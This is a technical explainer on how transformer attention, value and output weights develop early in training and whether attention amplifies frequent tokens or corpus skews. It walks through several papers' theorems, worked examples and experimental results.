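The value matrix works in a roundabout way. In the example it turns "nurse" partly into "said" and "thought", the words that come just before "she". The output matrix then turns those into the words that follow them. Multiplying the two matrices gives the overall effect of attending to a word, and it equals the interchangeability mapping times the context mapping. For "he" and "nurse", the calculation goes through "she":

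$$\Sigma_{\text{he},\text{she}}\times\Phi_{\text{she},\text{nurse}}=\tfrac1{36}\times\tfrac16=\tfrac{2}{432}$$

In units of 1/432, the effects on the two pronouns are:

| Effect on the score of | Attending to "nurse" | Attending to "pilot" | Attending to "said" | Attending to "thought" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| he | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the snippets, "he" never follows "nurse" and always follows "pilot". Yet attending to "nurse" raises "he" more than attending to "pilot" does, and attending to "pilot" raises both pronouns equally. This happens because the interchangeability mapping pools the counts for "she" and "he", and "she" has more of them. At this stage, the more common association between "nurse" and "she" has spread to "he" and outweighs the association between "pilot" and "he".

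The query-key matrix is built from the same numbers. At each position, each word so far, including the current one, gets the table's entry for the token that came next. The calculation subtracts the average of these entries from each word's entry, divides by the number of words, and credits the result to the pair formed by the current word and that word. At "said" in "nurse said she", the next word is "she", so "nurse" gets 4 and "said" gets 3. Subtracting the average of 3.5 and dividing by 2 leaves +¼ for "nurse" and −¼ for "said". In "pilot said he", "pilot" gets 1 and "said" gets 2, leaving −¼ for "pilot" and +¼ for "said".

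The last step averages over all the predictions, which only scales these numbers down. So at "said", attention first learns to give more weight to "nurse" and less to "pilot", although each word is the only clue to the pronoun in its snippet. "Nurse said she" and "pilot said he" occur once each, and the difference comes from "nurse thought she", a snippet that doesn't contain "said".

The example is invented, and so small that one snippet can change the result, but it shows how a pattern that is common in the training text can shape attention in a context where it appears no more often than a competing pattern. The weights involved are tiny, however, and Im and colleagues note that the early features have very little effect on the text the model generates.

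### How far the proof reaches

The theorem needs several conditions. Training must use plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, and every update must use the whole corpus (full-batch training). The initial weights must be zero or random and very small. With sequences of 200 predictions, a vocabulary of 3,000 and a learning rate of 0.005, the permitted standard deviation works out at about $2\times10^{-13}$, whereas GPT-2's weights started at 0.02. The number of steps also has a limit:

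$$s\le\frac1\eta\,\min\left(\frac{5}{8\sqrt T},\ \frac{1}{12L}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. For a three-layer model with the settings above, that is five steps.

Even within those five steps, the guarantee for attention is weak. The theorem places the query-key matrix within $13s^5\eta^5T$ of the formula. After five steps at these settings, the multiplier on $\bar Q$ is $35\eta^4$, while the permitted error is $40{,}625\,\eta^4$, more than a thousand times larger than the matrix the formula predicts. The bound tightens as the learning rate approaches zero, if the weights start at exactly zero. At the learning rates in the experiments, the evidence for the query-key formula comes from measurements.

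The trained weights closely match the formulas. Im and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their simplified model on 65,536 TinyStories samples, with a vocabulary of the 3,000 most common words. They used batches of 2,048 samples, so this was not full-batch training either. Using a learning rate of 0.005, they trained for 100 passes through the data (3,200 steps) and compared the weights with the formulas at checkpoints along the way. The cosine similarity never fell below 0.9995 for the query-key matrices, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9985 for the output matrix. A shorter run that split the text into word pieces, with a vocabulary of 10,000, gave much the same figures.

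Because cosine similarity ignores size, these results confirm the pattern of links between tokens but not the predicted growth with the first, second and fourth powers of the learning rate.

A second run used a learning rate of 0.05, at which the theorem doesn't cover even one step. All the matrices still had a similarity of at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 210. The model had made real progress but still had a lot left to learn.

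The most telling result for the question of attention comes from an intervention on the same model. Im and colleagues removed from one matrix at a time the part that pointed in the predicted direction, and measured the loss again:

| Predicted part removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.349 |
| Query-key matrix, layers 1 to 3 | 5.350, 5.352, 5.361 |
| Value matrix, layers 1 to 3 | 6.192, 6.526, 6.520 |
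| Output matrix | 8.287 |

Removing the corpus counts from the output matrix made the model do worse than guessing evenly, while removing them from a query-key matrix had little effect. This difference fits the theory, in which the query-key weights grow last. It also suggests that attention was still close to an even average over the context, and that corpus counts influenced the predictions almost entirely through the other two kinds of matrix.

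### Pythia's first 512 steps

Large models have many heads per layer, feed-forward networks and compressed embeddings, so nobody can read links between tokens directly off their weights. Im and colleagues reconstructed these links for Pythia-1.4B, an open 24-layer model whose developers released many intermediate versions. They gave the model each token on its own, recorded the token's vector at every layer, and used these vectors to convert each layer's average query-key matrix into a token-by-token table. They compared the correlations in each table with those in $\bar Q$, which they calculated from 100,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

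Early in training, the match was strong in every layer except the first. The weights then drifted away from the formula, starting with the earlier layers, and the drift was visible by step 512. Individual heads also diverged from one another. Heads specialised soonest in layer 13, the middle of the three layers that the researchers examined head by head, while heads in layer 2 were slower to pick up the pattern. Pythia's full training took 143,000 steps, so all of this happened in the first half percent.

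The comparison has two limits that matter for bias. Pythia was trained on the Pile, not OpenWebText, and when Im and colleagues repeated the embedding part of the analysis with a third corpus, FineWeb, they got very similar results. The method seems to detect statistics common to English web text, and it could easily miss whatever makes one corpus more skewed than another. They also rescaled each row of the predicted tables to length one. This makes sense for comparing different architectures, but it removes most of the difference in size between the rows of common and rare tokens, where a bias towards frequent text would show.

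### A corpus that is 80 percent one domain

The formulas do imply such a lean. Suppose 80 percent of the corpus comes from one domain and 20 percent from another. The two share no words, every training sequence comes from a single domain, and their internal statistics are alike. The result below follows from the algebra, but Im and colleagues neither state nor test it. The derivation leaves out the centring terms, which would add weak links between the domains.

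Let $p$ be a domain's share of the corpus. Every bigram entry is a share of all predictions, so it scales with $p$, and so does every entry of the context mapping. The value matrix multiplies the two, which gives $p^2$. The interchangeability mapping multiplies two bigram entries, so its product with the context mapping scales with $p^3$. According to the paper's appendix, $\bar Q$ then averages the scores over all sequences in the corpus, and only a share $p$ of them belongs to the domain, which gives $p^4$. Subtracting the average score within each sequence doesn't change the power, because every score in a sequence scales with $p^3$.

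| Weights | Scale with | 80 percent domain | 20 percent domain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $p$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 |
| Value | $p^2$ | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 to 1 |
| Query-key | $p^4$ | 0.41 | 0.0016 | 256 to 1 |

So the early query-key matrix is the most skewed towards the larger domain, far out of proportion to that domain's share of the text. The ratio of 256 is large, but it needs some interpretation.

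The lean toward the larger domain is equivalent to a delay in learning the smaller one. After many steps the query-key weights of a domain grow as $(p\,s\,\eta)^4/8$, so a domain with a quarter as much text as another takes four times as many steps to reach the same weights. Its weights after 400 steps match the larger domain's after 100, and by those points the model has trained on the same amount of text from each. The output and value weights follow the same rule. The gap looks very large at any single step because attention weights grow as a fourth power, slowly at first and then steeply.

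Each sequence in this set-up contains only one domain, so the two domains also don't compete for attention. They differ in how selective attention is. If the best word in a passage from the larger domain scores 0.1 above the rest, it gets about 11 percent more weight than each of the others. The matching lead in the smaller domain is 0.0004, which gives 0.04 percent more weight. When the model has started to pick out useful words in the larger domain, it is still taking an almost even average over text from the smaller one.

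It is doubtful how much of this carries over to real models, where two differences should make the lean smaller. First, the fourth power depends on the weights starting near zero. If the output and value matrices start with random numbers of ordinary size, the error signal reaches the query-key matrix at the first step, before counts build up in those two matrices. By the paper's gradient formula, that first update scales with $p$, so the ratio is 4 to 1. Second, developers usually train large models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. That ought to shrink the gap between weights with large and small gradients, though the theory doesn't cover Adam.

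But real domains share most of their common words, and as in the "nurse" and "pilot" examples, shared words let the larger pattern leak into the smaller one's contexts. A delay ends once the model has seen enough of the smaller domain. Leakage might also end as the model learns to tell the contexts apart, but the formulas stop applying well before that point.

### A few large columns

Saponati and colleagues take a different approach, describing the shape of the query-key matrix without assuming that training has just begun. They prove that each training step adds products of predicted and context tokens' vectors to this matrix. They then argue that next-token prediction makes these additions lopsided, so that a few columns of the matrix become much larger than the rest.

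A small invented example shows the idea. Let a context token have the vector (3, 1), and let it help to predict two tokens with the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2). With equal weight on both predictions, the predicted vectors add up to (3, 3), and the update is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}9&3\\9&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The two rows are the same size, but the first column is three times the second. The differences between the predicted tokens have evened out, while the context token contributed the same uneven vector each time. If a limited set of tokens keeps appearing as context for many different tokens, the columns where their vectors are large will keep growing.

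Next-token prediction can create that kind of imbalance because it runs in one direction. In a sequence of 200 tokens, the model uses the tenth as context for the 190 after it but predicts the tenth from only the 9 before it. BERT and similar models fill in masked words using the text on both sides, so tokens serve equally as context and as prediction targets. Saponati and colleagues show that this kind of training pushes the query-key matrix towards symmetry.

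The formal proof for the next-token case is less convincing than the picture. It assumes that most tokens serve as context more often than as targets. This can be true of most tokens, but the totals must be equal because every pairing has one of each. The squared sizes of a matrix's columns also add up to the same total as those of its rows, so columns can't be larger than rows on average, only more uneven. Yet the proof's intermediate result makes the rows more uneven, which by its own lemma suggests a few large rows.

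The evidence from trained models is better. Saponati and colleagues added up the sizes of the unusually large rows ($\bar r$) and the unusually large columns ($\bar c$) of each query-key matrix and computed

$$d=\frac{\bar r-\bar c}{\bar r+\bar c}$$

A score of −1 means that only columns stand out, and 1 that only rows do. These are medians across layers for some of the models:

| Model | Predicts | Score |
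|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | next token | −0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | next token | −0.58 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | next token | −0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | next token | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | next token | −0.17 |
| BERT-base | masked words | −0.08 |
| XLM-R-large | masked words | −0.02 |
| BERT-tiny | masked words | −0.79 |

Most next-token models lean clearly towards large columns, though the largest Llama leans only weakly. Most masked-word models hardly lean at all, but BERT-tiny leans more strongly than any next-token model in the table. The full list gives Llama 3 8B two scores, −0.65 and 0.01, without explaining the difference.

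To isolate the effect of the training task, Saponati and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on each of the two tasks. Both kinds of model started with a score of about zero, as random matrices do. Over 200,000 steps, the next-token models developed stronger column dominance, especially in their later layers. This happened on all three datasets, including Wikipedia. These runs used a variant of Adam and ordinary initial weights, so column dominance doesn't depend on the special conditions of Im and colleagues' theorem.

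A large column means that one entry of a context token's vector strongly affects its attention score for many queries. Tokens with a high value in that entry could then attract or repel attention almost regardless of what the model is predicting. If those tokens were the frequent ones, attention could persistently favour them. Saponati and colleagues did not check which tokens have high values in these entries.

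## The view that attention amplifies what is frequent

In Im and colleagues' formulas, early attention strongly favours the larger domain in a corpus, but the formulas apply only to the first few steps of training. Han and colleagues argue for the stronger view that this bias lasts, so that trained attention gives frequent tokens more weight than their frequency warrants. They reason that frequent tokens get larger updates early in training, which gives them a small lead in attention score, and that the softmax then turns this additive lead in score into a multiplicative lead in attention.

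The softmax step is simple arithmetic. Suppose a viewer's history contains six comedies and four dramas. If all ten films have the same score, each gets a tenth of the attention and the comedies together get 60 percent, so the softmax alone exaggerates nothing. If every comedy scores 0.5 higher than every drama, each comedy gets $e^{0.5}=1.65$ times the weight of a drama, and the comedies' share is

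$$\frac{0.6\times1.65}{0.6\times1.65+0.4}=0.71$$

| Comedies' lead in score | Comedies' share of attention | Ratio to dramas | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 2.5 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 80% | 4.1 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 92% | 11.1 | 7.39 |

The amplification ratio depends only on the lead in score. It would be the same if the history held nine comedies and one drama, or if the dramas had the lead. So the argument depends on whether frequency produces that lead.

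### The popularity proposition

Han and colleagues study a single attention head that looks back over a user's history to choose the next item. All occurrences of a token share one key, all keys start out equal, and training changes only the keys. In place of the usual loss they use $-\log M_X$, where $M_X$ is the exposure (total attention) of $X$, the token that really came next. For two tokens $a$ and $b$ they derive

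$$\text{amplification ratio}\ \ge\ \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta N}{d}\,\big\langle q,\ f_a(w_a-\bar w)-f_b(w_b-\bar w)\big\rangle-\frac{2\,\xi\,\lVert q\rVert}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The symbols are:

- $q$ is the query for which we want to know the attention, $\lVert q\rVert$ is its length, and the angle brackets stand for a dot product.
- $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the frequencies of the two tokens.
- $w_a$ is the average query in the training examples where $a$ is the right answer, $w_b$ is the same for $b$, and $\bar w$ is the average query over all examples.
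- $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ the number of training steps and $d$ the number of entries in a query or key.
- $\xi$ is a limit on how far later training moves any key off its early course.

The proof starts from the rule of observed minus predicted, which applies here because exposures come out of a softmax just as probabilities do. One training step moves the key of $a$ by

$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt d}\,(y_a-M_a)\,q$$

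where $y_a$ is 1 if $a$ is the right answer and 0 otherwise. At the start all scores are equal, so $M_a=f_a$. Over many examples, $y_a\,q$ averages $f_a w_a$, because $a$ is right in a fraction $f_a$ of them and the average query in those cases is $w_a$. The other term, $M_a\,q$, averages $f_a\bar w$. The average step is therefore

$$\frac{\eta f_a}{\sqrt d}\,(w_a-\bar w)$$

Each step moves the key towards the queries that require its token, by a distance that depends on the token's frequency. Han and colleagues then assume that $N$ steps move it $N$ times as far, apart from a remainder no longer than $\xi$. The lead in score is the dot product of $q$ with the difference between the two keys. The bound follows from Jensen's inequality (the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average), and the last term of the bound covers the worst case for the two remainders.

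Han and colleagues conclude that a platform that pools all its users' data will give popular products disproportionate exposure. They expect a platform that trains on each user's data separately to exaggerate that user's habits instead. They also expect the effect to compound when a platform retrains on choices its own recommendations have shaped.

### Which queries favour the frequent token

The more frequent token gains, according to Han and colleagues, when the query is "comparably aligned" with $w_a-\bar w$ and $w_b-\bar w$. Two lines of algebra show how much this leaves out. The first follows from the definition of $\bar w$ as the frequency-weighted average of all the $w_h$, and the second gives the lead in score when both alignments equal the same number $c$:

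$$\sum_h f_h\,\langle q,\,w_h-\bar w\rangle=\langle q,\ \bar w-\bar w\rangle=0$$

$$\frac{\eta N}{d}\,\big(f_a c-f_b c\big)=\frac{\eta N}{d}\,c\,(f_a-f_b)$$

The first line implies that no query can be positively aligned with every token. The second implies that the frequent token gains only if $c$ is positive. If $c$ is negative, the rarer token gains, and the proposition with $a$ and $b$ swapped shows that attention amplifies in the rarer token's favour, provided the remainder is small.

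Take a history of six comedies, three dramas and one documentary, and set $\eta N/d$ to 1. The alignments are invented, but each set has to satisfy the first line:

| | Comedy | Drama | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Alignment with a "serious" query | −0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting change in score | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Alignment with a "light" query | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
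| Resulting change in score | 0.60 | −0.45 | −0.15 |

When the query is for something serious, dramas lead documentaries by 0.20, and the amplification ratio is at least 1.22 in favour of dramas. When the query is for something light, documentaries lead by 0.30. Training has pushed both genres away from queries for something light, and has pushed dramas further because they were receiving more of the attention.

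With only two tokens, the condition fails altogether. In the history of six comedies and four dramas, a positive alignment with one genre means a negative alignment with the other. The two keys also move equally far. Comedies are the right answer 60 percent of the time, but because they already get 60 percent of the attention, each success raises their score by only 0.4. Dramas are right 40 percent of the time, and each success raises their score by 0.6. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.24 for both genres, so the more frequent token does not get larger updates in this case.

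Suppose training has given comedies a lead of 1 on queries that call for comedies, and dramas a lead of 1 on queries that call for dramas. Comedies then get 80 percent of the attention on the first kind of query and 36 percent on the second. Since 60 percent of queries are of the first kind, comedies get 62 percent of the attention on average, compared with their frequency of 60 percent. However large the lead, this average never rises above about 62 percent, and it falls back towards 60 as attention becomes completely selective. The table that runs from 60 to 92 percent is correct for each query, but it greatly overstates the amplification across queries when the context determines which genre has the lead.

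### What else the proposition assumes

The assumption about later training is also stronger than Han and colleagues' description of it. They say that the early advantage is not fully undone, but their formula multiplies the initial speed by the total number of training steps, so the keys must keep drifting at roughly their early speed until training stops. Otherwise, $\xi$ becomes large and the guarantee disappears. In support of the assumption, they point out that rare tokens contribute little to the average loss, so developers may stop training before the model has learned them properly. Whether early advantages survive in practice is an empirical question. But another lemma in the same paper, used to study retraining, confirms that a sufficiently flexible model trained with cross-entropy ends up reproducing the frequencies in its data, without amplification.

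The proposition also uses one number, $f_a$, for both a token's share of the history and how often it is the right answer. These two quantities may be close for someone who watches mostly comedies, but they can differ widely in text. A passage about a nurse may use "nurse" in one position out of twenty, while the chance that "nurse" comes next is near zero after "the nurse" and high after "she works as a".

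Even an amplification ratio above 1 can mislead, because an average of ratios can exceed 1 when attention favors neither token overall. Suppose two tokens are equally frequent, and half of all training runs give the first token twice the attention of the second while the other half do the reverse. The average ratio is (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25, whichever token is the numerator. Han and colleagues derive a similar effect for random errors in attention scores, which the softmax exaggerates as readily as it exaggerates frequency. If two tokens' scores vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the average ratio of their weights is 2.72.

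### What the usual loss rewards

With the substitute loss, a token gains attention when it is itself the right answer, which amounts to copying from the history. A language model gains by attending to "nurse" because it helps predict "she". Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, worked out what the ordinary cross-entropy loss does to attention scores. Write $\alpha_j$ for the attention weight on position $j$, and $g_j$ for how much the loss would fall per unit of extra weight on that position's value. The push on its score is

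$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\alpha_j\,\Big(g_j-\sum_k\alpha_k g_k\Big)$$

The part in brackets is the position's advantage, or how much more useful it is than the attention-weighted average. Suppose a head gives 60 percent of its attention to occurrences of "the", which have a usefulness of 0, and 40 percent to "nurse", which has a usefulness of 1. The average usefulness is then 0.4. "Nurse" gets a push of 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.24 and "the" gets 0.6 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.24, so attention moves away from "the", the more frequent word.

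Frequency still affects how fast a token's score changes, through $\alpha_j$, but usefulness determines whether the score rises or falls. If two tokens are equally useful and above average, the score of the more frequent one rises faster because its occurrences add up to a larger total update. If both are below average, its score falls faster. According to *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025), which derives the same rule, the scores stop changing once the tokens that share the attention are equally useful, or once one token has all of it.

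This rule does allow a small lead to grow. As Agarwal and colleagues explain, when a query attends more to a value, the errors at that query have more influence on how training adjusts the value. The value becomes more useful to the query, which raises its attention again. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) studied a simplified model with a set of value vectors, a softmax that mixes them, and one fixed target. The weights start out equal and the values start out random. They proved that as training adjusts both together, the ranking of the values by usefulness never changes, the gaps between them widen, and in the limit a single value gets all the attention. This can happen slowly, because the guaranteed decline of the other weights depends on the logarithm of training time.

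This is the best theoretical support for the idea that an early lead persists, but in this model the lead belongs to the value that was most useful at the start. Frequency plays no role because the model learns only one example. Frequent tokens would benefit only if their values became useful sooner. That is plausible, since in Im and colleagues' formulas the value weights form from corpus counts before attention has changed much. But the model's fixed target also excludes the varied contexts that might reverse such a lead.

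### Common words against distinctive ones

*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied a case with several contexts and the ordinary loss. It divided the words in a context into distinct tokens, which occur with only one possible next word, and common tokens, which occur with several. In an example from later work by Vashisht and Ramaswamy, the training text includes "cat sat on the mat", "dog sat on the rug" and "bird sat on the branch". When the model has to continue "cat sat on the", the word "sat" doesn't help because it appears in all three sentences, while "cat" identifies the answer.

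Tian and colleagues proved that distinct tokens in a one-layer transformer gain attention throughout training. They also proved that a common token loses attention if it is the only one, but the proof needs further conditions when there are several. A word like "the" can therefore lose attention even if it is the most frequent word in the corpus.

Frequency does decide between distinct tokens. Suppose two of them both point to the same next word, and one appears 1.5 times as often as the other in the contexts before it. Tian and colleagues found that the square of their attention ratio, minus one, grows in proportion to a factor $\chi$:

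$$\left(\frac{M_a}{M_b}\right)^2-1=\chi\left[\left(\frac{f_a}{f_b}\right)^2-1\right]$$

Here $f_a$ and $f_b$ are frequencies within those contexts, and $\chi$ starts at 1. The right-hand side starts at 1.5² − 1 = 1.25 and is 5 when $\chi$ reaches 4, which makes the attention ratio the square root of 6, or 2.45. The split between the two tokens has then gone from 60:40 to 71:29, almost exactly what a score advantage of 0.5 produces. Attention does amplify frequency here, but among words that are already informative.

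The growth then slows sharply, and attention seems to stop changing before it all goes to one token. The proof assumes very long sequences without position information, and an output layer that learns much faster than attention. In small experiments with ordinary gradient descent, attention concentrated on the most frequent of the distinct tokens. With Adam, the usual optimiser for large models, it concentrated on different subsets of distinct tokens depending on the learning rate. The preference for frequency may therefore be weaker in practice than in the theorem.

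Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, varied the relative speed of the two parts. In their one-layer model, each sequence has $m$ positions with distinct tokens and $n$ with background tokens. All the distinct tokens share the same lead $\mu$ in score, so their share of attention is

$$\alpha=\frac{m\,e^{\mu}}{m\,e^{\mu}+n}$$

The softmax calculation is the same as for the comedies and dramas, except that the rarer tokens have the lead. In one simulation there were 5 distinct positions and 50 background ones, so attention to the distinct tokens started at 9 percent. A lead of 3 raises it to 67 percent. The lead always grows, at a rate proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, so having many background tokens slows the shift at first but can't reverse it.

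The size of the lead depends on the learning rates. Until attention saturates, the output weights grow with the logarithm of training time. The lead grows with the square of that logarithm, multiplied by the ratio of the query-key learning rate to the output-value learning rate. If the output weights learn slowly, errors last longer and keep pushing attention towards the informative tokens.

To test this on real text, Vashisht and Ramaswamy used three datasets in which annotations mark the words relevant to each answer. They trained a six-layer model on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and one-layer models on subject-verb agreement and hate-speech detection. They then repeated the training with a higher learning rate for queries and keys only:

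| Task | Query-key learning rate | Examples with most attention on relevant words | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | × 20 | 12.7% → 43.0% | 56.1 → 56.9 |
| Subject-verb agreement | × 100 | 41.7% → 76.9% | 92.4 → 93.4 |
| Hate-speech detection | × 30 | 0% → 43.5% | 55.7 → 56.9 |

Attention became much sharper, but the test scores barely changed. The annotations mark which words are relevant, not which are rare, so the experiment doesn't measure whether attention shifted from frequent words to rare ones. It does show that sharper attention can go to the words a task needs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sharpening mainly favors frequent words.

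The almost unchanged scores also matter for bias, because a model can make up for unselective attention elsewhere, so a skewed attention pattern doesn't by itself imply a skewed answer. In their artificial task, Vashisht and Ramaswamy held attention on the distinct tokens at 20 percent, and the output side could still bring the loss close to zero.

### Attention in trained models

Evidence from full-size models fits the usefulness account better, though it doesn't exclude frequency. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how much attention each token in a document receives across all heads, after correcting for its position. Across 67 models and 850 documents, a model's ranking of the text had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the other 66. Deleting punctuation and spaces raised the figure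 slightly, so agreement about commas and full stops doesn't explain it.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, the ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with how strongly each token affected the model's output. Mamba and RWKV-4 models, which have no attention, depended on much the same tokens that attract attention in transformers. So whatever makes some words more influential than others doesn't seem to be specific to the softmax in attention. A shared preference for frequent or rare words could still contribute to the agreement, because all these models learned from similar text. But a model's agreement with models from other families stayed near zero until the model predicted text better than counts of adjacent word pairs do, so the shared pattern is not simply left over from the first, count-driven steps of training.

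The clearest sign of a frequency effect comes from copying. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, using the same logic for any token. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Niu and colleagues in which this copying got worse for rare tokens. It also cites a study of Pythia and GPT-2 that found no attention routes dedicated to rare tokens, and found that the models relied on neurons scattered across the feed-forward networks to process them. The copying failure would mean that attention itself favours frequent tokens only if it happens because attention doesn't find the earlier occurrence. The model could instead find it but have a poorly trained output vector for the rare token.

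## The view that frequency effects fade as the model learns to use context

Han and colleagues' popularity proposition holds only if an early lead in attention lasts until training stops. On a rival view, that lead is temporary, because a new model has no better basis for its predictions than frequency and relies on it less as it learns to use the context.

### A cycle of focus and dilution

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, worked out such a process for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. In their artificial training text, each token either repeats the one before it, with probability $\lambda$, or is a random draw from fixed frequencies $\pi$. One token is frequent and the rest are equally rare, as in a vocabulary of four tokens with frequencies of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

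All weights start close to zero, so the model gives each token a probability of 0.25. Observed minus predicted is then 0.45 for the frequent token and −0.15 for each rare one. Attention still spreads evenly over a long history, so every context looks the same to the model and the pushes are the same everywhere. As a result, the embedding matrix $W_0$ and the output matrix $W_1$ collapse onto a single direction $\alpha$:

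$$W_0\propto\pi\,\alpha^{\top}\qquad W_1\propto\alpha\Big(\pi-\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\mathbf 1\Big)^{\top}$$

All four embeddings now point in the same direction and differ only in length. The frequent token's embedding is seven times as long as the others. The query and key matrices have hardly changed, for the same reason as in Im and colleagues' formulas.

Next, the model reaches a point where it predicts the overall frequencies in every context. The embeddings and output weights stop improving, and attention starts to grow along the same direction:

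$$\frac{dW_Q}{dt}=c\,\alpha\alpha^{\top}W_K\qquad\frac{dW_K}{dt}=c\,\alpha\alpha^{\top}W_Q$$

Each matrix grows in proportion to the other, so both grow exponentially. The constant $c$ is proportional to $\lambda$, which means that attention grows only if the current token helps to predict the next one. The score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ becomes $k\,\pi_i\pi_j$, with a factor $k$ that increases over time. In the example, the frequent token's share of attention changes like this:

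| $k$ | When the current token is the frequent one | When the current token is a rare one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 99% | 81% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 89% |

This is the focus stage, and it counts as amplification because the token makes up only 70 percent of the text. If $k$ could grow without limit, both columns would approach 100 percent.

Chen and colleagues' gradient formula also explains why the focus doesn't last, although they don't spell out this step. When attention starts to grow, the push on the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is proportional to $u_iu_j$, where

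$$u_i=\pi_i\Big(\pi_i-\sum_k\pi_k^2\Big)$$

Here the sum is 0.52, so $u$ is 0.126 for the frequent token and −0.042 for each rare one. The product is positive when the frequent token attends to itself and negative when a rare token attends to it. Gradient descent would therefore lower the rare tokens' attention to the frequent one if it could adjust each score separately. It can't, because all the embeddings lie on one line, so the larger, positive effect raises both scores. The rare tokens' focus on the frequent token is a side effect of embeddings that differ only in length.

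As attention grows, the same pushes reach the embeddings. Let $\gamma_1$ be the length of the frequent token's embedding along the shared direction and $\gamma_r$ that of a rare token's. Chen and colleagues prove that the quantity

$$(1-\pi_1)\,\gamma_1-(|\mathcal V|-1)\,\pi_1\,\gamma_r$$

grows exponentially. At the start of this stage the lengths are proportional to the frequencies, which gives 0.3 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0. From there the two lengths have to move in opposite directions. The frequent token's embedding grows while the rare ones shrink, and a shorter embedding produces smaller scores, so the rare tokens attend less to the frequent one. This is the dilution stage.

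The model can now distinguish the frequent token from the rare ones, but it still treats the rare ones alike. If their frequencies were equal, training could stall here. In a version with three tokens, Chen and colleagues raised the frequency of one rare token by $\delta$ and lowered the other's by the same amount. This difference creates an instability, proportional in strength to $\delta$, that pushes the embeddings off their shared line. The embeddings gain a second direction, which can separate the rare tokens, and a new cycle begins.

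In experiments with four tokens of frequency 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, every token attended increasingly to the most frequent one between steps 350 and 550. Afterwards, that token kept attending to itself, while the others attended to it less and their embeddings shrank. The pattern then repeated with the second most frequent token in place of the first.

Chen and colleagues also trained the same simple model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on TinyStories. In one six-token test sequence from WikiText, they tracked how attention from the word "continue" was distributed during training. It was spread out at first, then concentrated on the whitespace token, one of the most frequent, then spread out again and finally concentrated on "continue" itself. The results on TinyStories were similar. On real text, the embeddings of even the most frequent tokens sometimes shrank,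 which they attribute to variation between batches.

The last step, in which words attend to themselves, may be specific to this model. A normal transformer adds the output of attention to the vector already at each position, so it keeps information about the current token even if the token doesn't attend to itself. This model lacks that connection and can identify the current token only by attending to it. It also lacks layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors inside most transformers. Chen and colleagues list layer normalisation, multiple layers and multiple heads as future work.

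### Replacing attention with its average

A test on full-size models comes from Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They asked what happens to a model's predictions if every attention head behaves as it does on average. For each head, they ran the model over a corpus and recorded $W_{st}$, the average attention that token $s$ gives to token $t$ when $t$ is in its context, and $\mu_t$, the average value that $t$ passes on. These averages are the head's mean field. In a particular text, the head's output is then replaced with

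$$\hat z=\sum_t\hat A_t\,\mu_t\qquad\hat A_t=\frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t'}W_{st'}}$$

where the sums run over the tokens present. Suppose that "said" on average gives 0.2 of its attention to "nurse", 0.1 to "the" and 0.1 to itself. In "the nurse said", these rescale to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. "Nurse the said" would give the same result, because the averages contain no information about order.

Adler and colleagues made this replacement in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 points in training. For about the first 100 steps, the replacement changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths, while the loss fell by more than 3. So what the models learned in those steps did not depend on word order or on the particular context.

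The gap began to open around step 128, after about 270 million tokens, and widened sharply as induction heads formed, at roughly steps 1,000 to 2,000. This happened at the same token count in all three models, although the largest has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest. OLMo-2, the only other model family with saved versions from so early in training, seems to follow the same pattern, though it has few data points in this period. By the end of training, larger models had a lower loss than smaller ones, but with averaged attention their losses were about the same. Almost all the benefit of size therefore came from processing specific to the context.

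These measurements are also relevant to whether frequent tokens gain an early lead in attention. At the start of training, a token drew attention in proportion to its frequency, an amplification ratio of about 1. Within individual heads, this ratio varied between tokens by a factor of only about 1.5, as random weights would produce. The average attention pattern hardly changed until step 128, even as the loss fell steeply. By the end of training, the variation within heads had grown to a factor of more than 20.

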